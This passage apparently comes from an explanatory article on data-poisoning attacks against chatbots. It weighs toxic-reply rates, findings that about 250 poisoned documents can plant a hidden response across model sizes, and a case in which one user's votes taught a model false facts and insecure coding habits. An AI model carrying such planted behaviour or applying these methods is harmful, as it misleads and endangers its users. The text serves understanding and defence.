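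A rate of 0.2 per cent can still matter for a busy chatbot. Over the 96,000 messages that Tay sent, it would come to about 190 toxic replies. But the claim that 1 per cent was sufficient could lead a developer to expect a chatbot that regularly insults polite users, which the figures don't support.

The tests of Optimus don't support it either, because they used much higher shares. Even then, Cheruvu and colleagues found almost no toxic replies to harmless contexts in their main experiments. Their toxic examples came from different datasets than the harmless ones, so the models could learn to be toxic only in the kinds of conversation where toxicity had appeared. In the 2023 experiment, the hostile agents joined the same small talk as everyone else, which is closer to what would happen on a public website.

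The number of poisoned conversations may also matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden response in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The experiment by Weeks and colleagues can't separate the effects of number and share, because its training set was always the same size. One per cent always meant about 600 toxic messages, and 10 per cent about 6,000.

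If the number of malicious conversations matters more than their share of the total, a popular chatbot isn't safe just because trolls are a tiny minority of its users. The number is most likely to matter more in attacks that target a rare word or phrase. Harmless conversations hardly ever contain it, so adding more of them does little to counteract what the chatbot has learned about it. To make a chatbot abusive towards everyone, an attacker has to outweigh the harmless replies to ordinary messages, so the share should still matter.

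Attackers can also corrupt a chatbot without getting it to imitate their messages. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could use upvotes and downvotes, which are explicit labels, to teach a model false facts and insecure programming habits that then affected its answers to other users.
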